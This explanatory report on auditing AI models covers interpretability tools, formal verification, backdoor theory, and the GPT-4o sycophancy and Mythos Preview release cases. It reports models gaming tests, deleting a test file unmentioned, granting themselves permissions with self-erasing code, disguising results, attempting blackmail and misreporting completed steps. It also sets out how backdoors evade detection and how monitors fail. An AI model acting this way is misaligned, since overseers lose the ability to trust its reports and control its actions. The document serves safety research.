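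Evaluators can also use natural flaws that people discovered later, and check whether an audit would have found them in time. OpenAI did this with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and its audit would have found the behaviour. But Anthropic has said that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the serious misalignment behind its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. Such cases avoid the problem of artificial flaws, but they include only flaws that were eventually discovered, so an audit could do extremely well on them and still miss every flaw that nobody has noticed.

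Planted flaws can reveal specific weaknesses in an audit, even if they are a poor guide to its overall detection rate. Anthropic learned from the model with the memory file that its audit could miss behaviour that builds up over several sessions. The developer can add tests for such behaviour and plant a new flaw to see whether they work, without first knowing how often such flaws arise naturally.

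## Evidence from model internals

Most of the audits described so far judge a model by what it writes and does. People who have its weights can also examine the calculations behind its behavior. If an AI agent deletes a company's backups, examining these calculations may help show whether it made a mistake or took a step it internally represented as forbidden. Outsiders can usually do this only with open models, whose weights anyone can download.

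### How researchers read a model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of the text. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) studies open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, in which each list has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because models represent a concept as a pattern across many of the numbers, and the patterns overlap.

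The simplest tool for finding a pattern is a probe. A researcher records activations on texts that have some property and on similar texts that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. This gives a pattern v. To score a new list of activations h, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers in v and h and adds up the results. A high score means h resembles the first group. For example, a probe for unauthorised deletion could come from 500 cases in which an agent didn't have permission to delete files and 500 in which it did.

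A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature and each z is the strength of that feature. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Wu and Che's dictionary has 65,536 features, and Wu and Che treat the names as hypotheses.

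Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers add a multiple of a pattern to strengthen it, subtract a multiple to weaken it, or remove the pattern completely (ablation), and then check whether the model behaves differently.

Another approach is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Anthropic took transcripts in which Claude Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the finished model and its pretrained version continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or to destroy something. Anthropic struggled to trace these changes to particular features. A plain text search of the training data sometimes worked better, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

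A model's pretrained version can also help detect hidden intentions. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity. Amram removed any answers that revealed this, then used the pretrained version to calculate how probable each remaining answer would be from an assistant with that desire and from an ordinary one. A single answer is usually only slightly more probable from one than from the other, so Amram combined the evidence from 30 answers. The method scored 94%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, while GPT-4.1 scored 48% when asked to classify the same answers.

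The method uses probabilities rather than activations, and a pretrained model from a different family did nearly as well. Outsiders could therefore try it on a closed model's answers, but they would first have to suspect the right intention. An intention that arose in training may also leave different traces from one a researcher put in the instructions.

### Putting activations into words

The newest tools produce text that people can read directly. Anthropic's activation verbalizer is an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to write a short description of the activations for one fragment of text. The verbalizer can make up details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears in the descriptions of several fragments.

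Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which works as follows:

1. Researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, for the current fragment and all later ones.
2. They average these effects over 1,000 texts, which removes whatever is peculiar to one text.
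3. They multiply a new list of activations by this average and convert the result into a score for every word fragment in the model's vocabulary, as the model itself does at its last layer.

The highest-scoring words are those the activations generally make the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them in this conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answers 6 instead of 8, so it was using the pattern to work out its answer.

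Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. An auditor can use the lens without accepting the comparison. Anthropic released the code, and Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Claims about what the lens shows in Claude are harder to check, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

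### Suggesting where to look

Developers have far more transcripts than people can read. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose which ones to examine using features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active than in about 99% of a comparison set. Another model then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded harmless groups, such as those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

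In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for the files that would determine its score. In another, a fault in the training set-up had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that training on such cases might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

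For this use, a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read a transcript. A good lead also produces evidence that doesn't depend on the tool. Once someone has found the search for scoring files, a sceptic can confirm it from the list of commands without accepting any claims about features.

The Jacobian lens can give clues to a model's hidden aim even when the model isn't misbehaving. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on the auditing-game model, which had learned to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared for a version of the model without the planted aim. This is promising, but the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

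They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers. These words already appeared after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so they may partly reflect those documents rather than what the model was about to do.

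### What Mythos Preview didn't write down

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes several cases in which internal evidence provided information beyond the model's written reasoning. Most come from early versions of the model.

- The model had to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added a line to its code that read "No_macro_used=True". It wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".
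- The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its repair broke another test, so it deleted that file and didn't mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the text fragments, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests.
- The model gave itself permissions that it wasn't supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. A comment in the code said this would keep later file comparisons tidy. The verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

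The logs showed the bad action in all these cases. The internal evidence mainly concerned the motive, which matters because a developer would respond differently to clumsiness than to concealment. But Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about graders affected what the model did.

Internal evidence can also support an innocent explanation. In another case, the model came across an answer it had been told not to look up. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, which suggests the discovery was an accident. Features for cheating became active only afterwards, as the model used the answer and made its result look less precise to avoid suspicion. In this case the cover-up was also visible in the written reasoning, where the model wrote that its margin of error should not look "implausibly tight".

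The verbalizer added the most information when the model's reasoning and replies showed nothing unusual. In one test, a credit-union customer made remarks that hinted at suicide. The model discussed the customer's distress in its reasoning and offered crisis line details, but the verbalizer described the conversation as an AI safety test.

In Anthropic's automated audit, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it had recognised a test, usually without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real work inside the company showed such signs. So the verbalizer doesn't describe everything as a test, although Anthropic cautions that it might mislabel real situations as tests more often when the stakes are higher.

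Anthropic has since reported similar evidence in its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Analyses of the model's internals indicate that it represents some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

### Confirming a mechanism

A feature may be active during a failure without causing it. To test whether it contributes, researchers change the feature and see whether the failure becomes more or less common. Any large disturbance might disrupt the behaviour, so they should also try an unrelated change of similar size and check that the model can still do other tasks.

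Wu and Che applied this kind of test to planted flaws. They trained two open models, Mistral and Qwen, to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for the ancient system of astronomy in which planets move on epicycles, or to recommend the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then looked for the cause:

1. They trained a shared dictionary of features on four other models, which they call a reference atlas.
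2. They rebuilt as much as they could of the flawed model's activations from these shared features, using neutral text.
3. They trained a second dictionary on whatever was left over, which should include anything unusual about the flawed model.
4. They picked the six leftover features that were most specific to answers with the planted flaw, and suppressed them while the model was writing.

The top feature for the dessert was active on phrases such as "Assistant: Consider Lunaria Mousse". Suppressing the six features reduced the average rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to 0% across all three flaws and both models. When Wu and Che intervened only while the model was reading the question, the rate stayed at 100%, even at four times the strength. The features therefore seem to take effect as the model writes.

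This is strong evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else. The rate of the planted behaviour on ordinary questions was 0% both before and after the intervention, so it couldn't reveal damage to the model's other abilities. Wu and Che say that the intervention can make answers generic, and a model that gives only generic answers would also stop promoting a dessert. They knew what they had planted when they chose the features, so the experiment confirmed a known failure rather than finding an unknown one.

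A second experiment examined behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen refused all of one set of political questions, and answered all of another in terms of law and order rather than individual rights. Suppressing a group of leftover features reduced these rates from 100% to 64% and 42% respectively, and barely affected 100 unrelated tasks. Since much of the behaviour remained, these features are probably not its only cause.

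Changing a feature can also have the opposite effect from the one its name would probably lead people to expect. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it hadn't been given. Weakening a feature for unsafe code made the model solve the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused it. In other experiments, strengthening patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less.

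The most useful causal test for an auditor may be one that turns off a model's recognition that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the blackmail scenario described earlier. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and later "leverage" and "threat". The model blackmailed nobody in 180 runs. When the researchers ablated the patterns for about 30 words and fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. If the ablation had no effect, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated runs would be less than 1 in 8,000.

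The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. It still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. The experiment revealed a failure that had not appeared in 180 clean runs, though only in an altered model that no customer will use.

The result for Mythos Preview was milder. Steering that weakened its recognition of tests made it more willing to help people with harmful requests, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with this steering, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without any.

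### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A developer would most like to use these tools to show that a model has no mechanism for deception. The tools have gaps that make it hard to show that such a mechanism is absent.

Wu and Che's atlas left between 31% and 53% of the variation in activations unexplained, even for the models it was trained on, and a flaw could be in that part. Their second dictionary covers some of what remains, but the method treats anything that all the reference models share as normal, so flattery won't stand out if all of them flatter their users.

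The Jacobian lens has different gaps. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. Some behaviour also doesn't depend on these patterns. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in them, the model identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish is apparently so well practised that it doesn't need the patterns. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not need them either. For example, a model that had falsified results thousands of times in training could do so again without the lens showing "fake".

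Two tools can also disagree about the same event. When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned grading, but the sparse autoencoder showed no active feature for grading. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include one. If Anthropic had used only the autoencoder, it would have found no sign that the model was thinking about a grader.

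A tool's finding may have more than one explanation. In one session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a risky setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, which might suggest deliberate wrongdoing, but the verbalizer described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A clean result can be ambiguous too. If a "deception" feature is inactive, the model may be honest, or it may represent its deception as ordinary helpfulness.

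Probes may also fail on cases unlike their training examples. Anthropic trained a probe to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested, using invented prompts, some of which openly said "this is a test". Its scores were noisy and only weakly related to the verbalizer's findings in realistic audits. Similarly, a probe for lying trained on false statements about geography might miss an agent that writes a misleading report in which every sentence is true. Researchers could train a better probe on natural cases of careful deception, but they would first need to find such cases.

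Finally, auditors can examine activations only for inputs that someone has run. For example, the model that cheated on programming tasks produced no signal in the lens when it answered questions about other subjects. If no tester tries a flaw's rare trigger, the mechanism behind the flaw may stay inactive throughout the audit. Auditors would then have to find it in the weights, perhaps through the kind of proof discussed in the next section.

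### Whether a scan could clear a model for release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers should aim for something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it when testing their most capable models. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027, but feared that very powerful AI might arrive before the tools were ready.

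The best argument for his position is that a model could pass any number of tests if it recognises them. Internal evidence depends less on how the model behaves when tested. Anthropic also avoided using features directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview, which gives the model less opportunity to learn to evade them.

Experiments with the lens give this argument some support. The pattern for a concept was much stronger when researchers told Claude not to think about it than when they never mentioned it, though weaker than when they told Claude to concentrate on it. It may therefore be hard for a model to hide a thought on request, though training could make it better at this.

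By contrast, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools make too many errors and leave too much unexplained for anyone to be confident that the tools have missed nothing. Deception may not correspond to one neat pattern, and a more capable model might learn to evade the tools. He didn't think behavioural tests could be highly reliable either. He therefore recommended several imperfect layers of protection, including internal evidence. Checks that work in very different ways are less likely to miss the same flaws.

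The two positions are partly compatible, since tools could detect most problems and still miss a carefully deceptive model. The 2026 results show that the tools have become much more useful, as Amodei hoped, but the results also fit Nanda's account of the remaining difficulty. The lens and the verbalizer have produced good leads and some convincing causal evidence, but nobody has measured how often they would find a well-hidden flaw that arose naturally. In audits of planted flaws, tools that looked useful by themselves often did little to help the auditor.

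*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that release decisions shouldn't wait for evidence from model internals to improve. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper proposes similar conditions for AI. Each approval would cover one specific use and require independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible organisation, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. A system that lacked any of these would not be approved, however well it did on the others.

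Understanding a problem doesn't fix it. In one medical study, a model's activations revealed hazards 53 percentage points more often than its answers reflected them. A hospital could know exactly where its chatbot represents a dangerous drug interaction, and the chatbot could still fail to warn the patient.

Their argument is convincing when people can check each output, as when a radiologist reviews possible tumours marked by a program. It is less convincing when a rare failure could do irreversible harm, because monitoring and withdrawal help only after something has gone wrong. The comparison with surgeons is also imperfect, because a surgeon with a dangerous habit harms one patient at a time, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy at once.

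## Proofs and theoretical limits

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those no auditor would think to try. Researchers already use such proofs to show that certain failures are absent in small neural networks.

### How a verifier works

Formal verification of a neural network f starts with a set of inputs X and a property ψ (psi) that every output should have. The claim is ∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)). A program called a verifier returns a proof, a counterexample, or "undecided" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse.

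Here is a network with only two neurons, adapted from a calculation by Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Its inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. The neurons compute h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. A verifier can look for an upper limit on y in several ways:

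1. **Intervals.** Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron gives at most 2 and y is at most 4. This is too cautious, because a + b and a − b can't both equal 2.
2. **Linear bounds.** For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the line z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2, so y is at most 3. The b terms cancel, which the interval method misses.
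3. **Splitting into cases.** If both neurons are above zero, y = 2a. If only one is, y is a + b or a − b. If neither is, y = 0. None of these can exceed 2.

| Claim | Intervals | Linear bounds | Splitting into cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| y never exceeds 3 | Undecided | Proved | Proved |
| y never exceeds 2.5 | Undecided | Undecided | Proved |
| y never exceeds 1.5 | Undecided | Undecided | Counterexample: a = 1, b = 0 gives y = 2 |

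Splitting always gives an answer eventually, but 300 neurons can produce up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP and no known method is always fast. Leading verifiers therefore start with linear bounds and split only where necessary.

Coarse bounds get worse in deeper networks because errors in each layer carry over to the next. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds with intervals to save memory, the results shifted by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

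### What verifiers can handle

Verification researchers hold a yearly competition on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 sets. In 2026, the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The table shows some of its results.

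| What the network does | Number of weights | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for a whole range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The settings break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
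| Recognises objects in photos | 138 million | Small changes to one photo don't change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These networks are tiny compared with leading language models. The open model Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, over 7,000 times as many as the photo network. Language models also use a more complicated design called a transformer, and the competition's benchmark for image-recognising transformers uses networks with no more than 76,000 weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) tries to connect language models to an older type of mathematical model with established verification tools. It acknowledges that people still check language models mainly by probing and testing them.

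The proofs about the photo network are also limited in scope, because each covers only small changes to a single picture. Nobody has proved that the network recognises every photo of a bus.

A sceptic can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but has to trust the verifier when it reports a proof, and verifiers have bugs. In the competition, the winner gave one incorrect answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which its creators built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no such answers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a sceptic can check them with a separate program.

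### The specification gap

A proof covers only what people can state mathematically. The difference between that statement and what they actually want is called the specification gap.

The sentence benchmark shows how the gap arises. One of its networks is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. To cover other ways of asking the same question, the benchmark's creators generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to help turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest possible box around the results. The verifier checks every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated could lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that helps produce the numbers.

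The claim "This model does not deceive its users" is hard to formalise because a definition would have to cover what is true, what the model represents as true and what the user will come to believe. Engineers might instead prove that the model never contradicts a given database, but the model could still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper argues that AI systems as safety-critical as critical infrastructure should meet standards at least as strict, and that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their system is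 safe. David Dalrymple, a co-author, has directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme funded by the British government and based on this approach.

The main objection is that the proof fails if the world model is wrong, and an accurate mathematical model of human bodies or societies may be impossible to build. One competition benchmark has this problem on a small scale, with a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can list every image a camera might record, so the benchmark's creators replaced the camera with a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, but a real camera might record something the second network never generates, such as a flock of birds.

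Supporters can reply that people can inspect and improve a world model more easily than the hidden assumptions in a set of tests. This argument is good when applied to power grids, where engineers already have equations for the limits that matter. Even there, the benchmark tests changes in demand that don't exactly follow physical laws. For a general chatbot, the approach would need a usable definition of honesty, which nobody has written.

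### Shorter proofs from explanations

Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to prove something about it without checking every case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on a one-layer transformer that picks the largest number in a list.

Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Checking every list takes 64^4, or about 17 million, runs. But if the network gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies it, researchers can check these two steps separately. Comparing the attention each pair of numbers receives takes about 2,000 checks, and testing whether the network copies each number correctly takes 64. The real proofs are more complicated because the network only approximately follows such a rule.

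*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a higher guarantee for less computation, so the method also tests explanations. This would be useful for the features in the previous section whose names are only hypotheses.

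The main obstacle is structureless errors, Gross and colleagues' term for small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 of them, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If they are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 100, which can make the guarantee useless. The transformer in this study also lacked some standard components of language models, and including them would probably add more errors.

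### Estimating behaviour without running the model

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could give up worst-case proof and rely on typical behaviour instead. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has been developing methods of this kind. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on inputs.

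In the two-neuron network, for example, suppose a and b now follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then a + b and a − b each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. If z follows such a curve, max(0, z) averages √2/√(2π), or about 0.56, so y averages about 1.13. In deeper networks the values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method tracks their averages, their correlations and some further statistics describing how they depart from a bell curve, and updates all of these at each layer.

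Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks n neurons wide, the best version of their method can reach the same high accuracy as sampling in about 1/n of the time. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method's squared error was sometimes more than 100 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

However, the networks in these experiments had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. Trained networks remain an open problem. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is possible for a board game but difficult for human conversation. Finally, its estimates are accurate on average over many random networks, so a developer couldn't use them to prove that a particular model never fails.

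### Rice's theorem

Some limits apply however good the methods become. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior (as opposed to its code) has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It follows that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a company's backups. With such a checker, a person could find out whether any program P halts by writing a new program that runs P without giving it access to the backups, then deletes them if P finishes. The new program would delete the backups exactly when P halts, so the checker's answer would also determine whether P halts.

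The theorem rules out a checker that accepts every program, always answers and is never wrong, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular AI system. Neural network verifiers avoid the contradiction by handling only a restricted type of program. A network performs a fixed number of operations for each fragment of text, so it always halts, and there are only finitely many inputs up to a given length. In principle, a verifier could therefore settle any precise question about a single response, though the number of cases is a practical obstacle. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is harder to check because its behaviour also depends on what those programs do.

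Engineers can also design a system so that the important property is easy to prove. For example, they can send the model's commands through a small program that never passes on a command to delete backups, and then verify only that program. Whatever the model writes, it can't delete the backups by this route, but the proof doesn't cover other routes, such as the model persuading an employee to delete them.

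Making the network itself easier to verify may reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained to resist small changes in pixel brightness. When the training allowed for changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0% of images would stay correctly classified under any such change. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

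### Planted flaws that are practically impossible to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone hired to train a model can plant a flaw, called a backdoor, that the customer can't detect efficiently. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve in practice.

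Any model can be given a flaw that a customer who can only run the model has no efficient way to detect. No efficient method will find even one input on which the flawed model and the original differ. For certain training methods, the customer can't tell a flawed model from a sound one even with the weights and the training data. A customer with unlimited computing power could find the flaw, but on real computers the search would take far too long.

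The customer may still be able to remove a backdoor that they can't find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that Goldwasser and her co-authors also proved this is possible for models that satisfy a certain smoothness condition. The customer modifies the model so that any backdoor stops working, without learning whether it had one.

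### When detection is possible

Christiano and colleagues study an easier task, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. This would help a company monitor a model in use, but it isn't an ex ante check. They define the task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a normal function from some class of functions, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the normal function on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
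4. A defender receives either the normal function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can learn a new version of the function from its answers to a random sample of inputs. If the attacker altered one answer in a million and the defender samples 1,000 inputs, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample contains no altered answer. The new version will then probably give the normal answer on the trigger, and its disagreement with the original exposes the flaw. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote.

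This works only if a small sample is enough to learn the function. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

With realistic computing power, the defender can still win whenever functions in the class can be learned efficiently. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow an even faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and a random input has about a one in a million chance of following a particular path of 20 tests. If the tree has 1,000 possible endings, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs will reach one that takes 20 tests or more. The defender can therefore count the tests and treat any input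 that takes that many as suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all logical circuits of manageable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so none works for all neural networks either.

Looking for unusual activity inside a system can fail even in simple cases. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on only one input. On that input, each part of the formula receives signals that it also often receives on ordinary inputs, so a defender who watched the parts one at a time would notice nothing unusual.

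### What the theorems imply for accidental flaws

The impossibility results involve an attacker who designs a flaw to be undetectable. Ordinary training has no such attacker, and Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction by accident. The theorems therefore don't show that accidental flaws are undetectable. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can find every flaw in every network, so a developer who claims to have a reliable scanner has to specify the kinds of model and flaw it works for.

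There is some further evidence that flaws learned from data are easier to uncover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a flaw only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn from these labels which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both attacker and defender succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

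This is less helpful to someone looking for an unknown flaw, because they have no examples of the trigger. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from discovering that a flaw exists.

The encouraging results of Christiano and colleagues are also hard to apply to accidental flaws. In their game, the trigger is random, so a newly learned version of the function is unlikely to share the flaw. But an accidental flaw arises from the training itself. If a model has learned to behave well only when it sees signs of a test, a second model trained in a similar way may learn the same thing, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the flaw. A defence that examines how the model reached its answer wouldn't have this weakness, but researchers have few examples beyond decision trees.

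Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game because they can examine the whole training process. In the construction that defeats every efficient defence, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger. A company that buys a model from an untrusted supplier may have no record of the training and may face a real attacker. For this company, the worst case is a practical concern, and a clean scan of the weights doesn't rule out a planted flaw.

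## Failures that pre-release checks caught or missed

Large language models are far too big to prove safe, so developers decide whether to release them based on test results and staff judgement. In April 2025, the two conflicted at OpenAI.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching updates to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Automated tests covered the model's personality and abilities such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests checked mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause. Experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for it, which the company called a vibe check. Finally, an A/B test measured how a small number of users reacted to the new version.

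The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had to weigh these few subjective remarks against the good results, and it released the update.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on 24 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so a flaw could reach many of them in four days.

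The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this flaw. OpenAI had trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also used these ratings, so a version that had learned to please users was likely to do well in it.

A quick test would probably have shown whether the new version was more sycophantic than the old one. For example, testers could have given both versions the same 200 terrible business plans, each from a user who was excited about the idea, and counted how often each version praised them. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company added tests for sycophancy afterwards.

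Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. This is easier to say in hindsight, because testers may also dislike a good update. The testers reported only an impression, without example conversations to support it. If OpenAI had asked them to collect the conversations that felt wrong, other people could have judged those conversations and turned them into a test. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

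### A 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Claude Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that the company added another step. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and it couldn't act as an agent in the company's internal tools. Anthropic ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including:

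- a large automated audit, and a second version of it that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested
- checks for sandbagging
- a replay of a week's real requests from staff to coding agents
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure. But the testers found that it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and staff started using the model on their recommendation.

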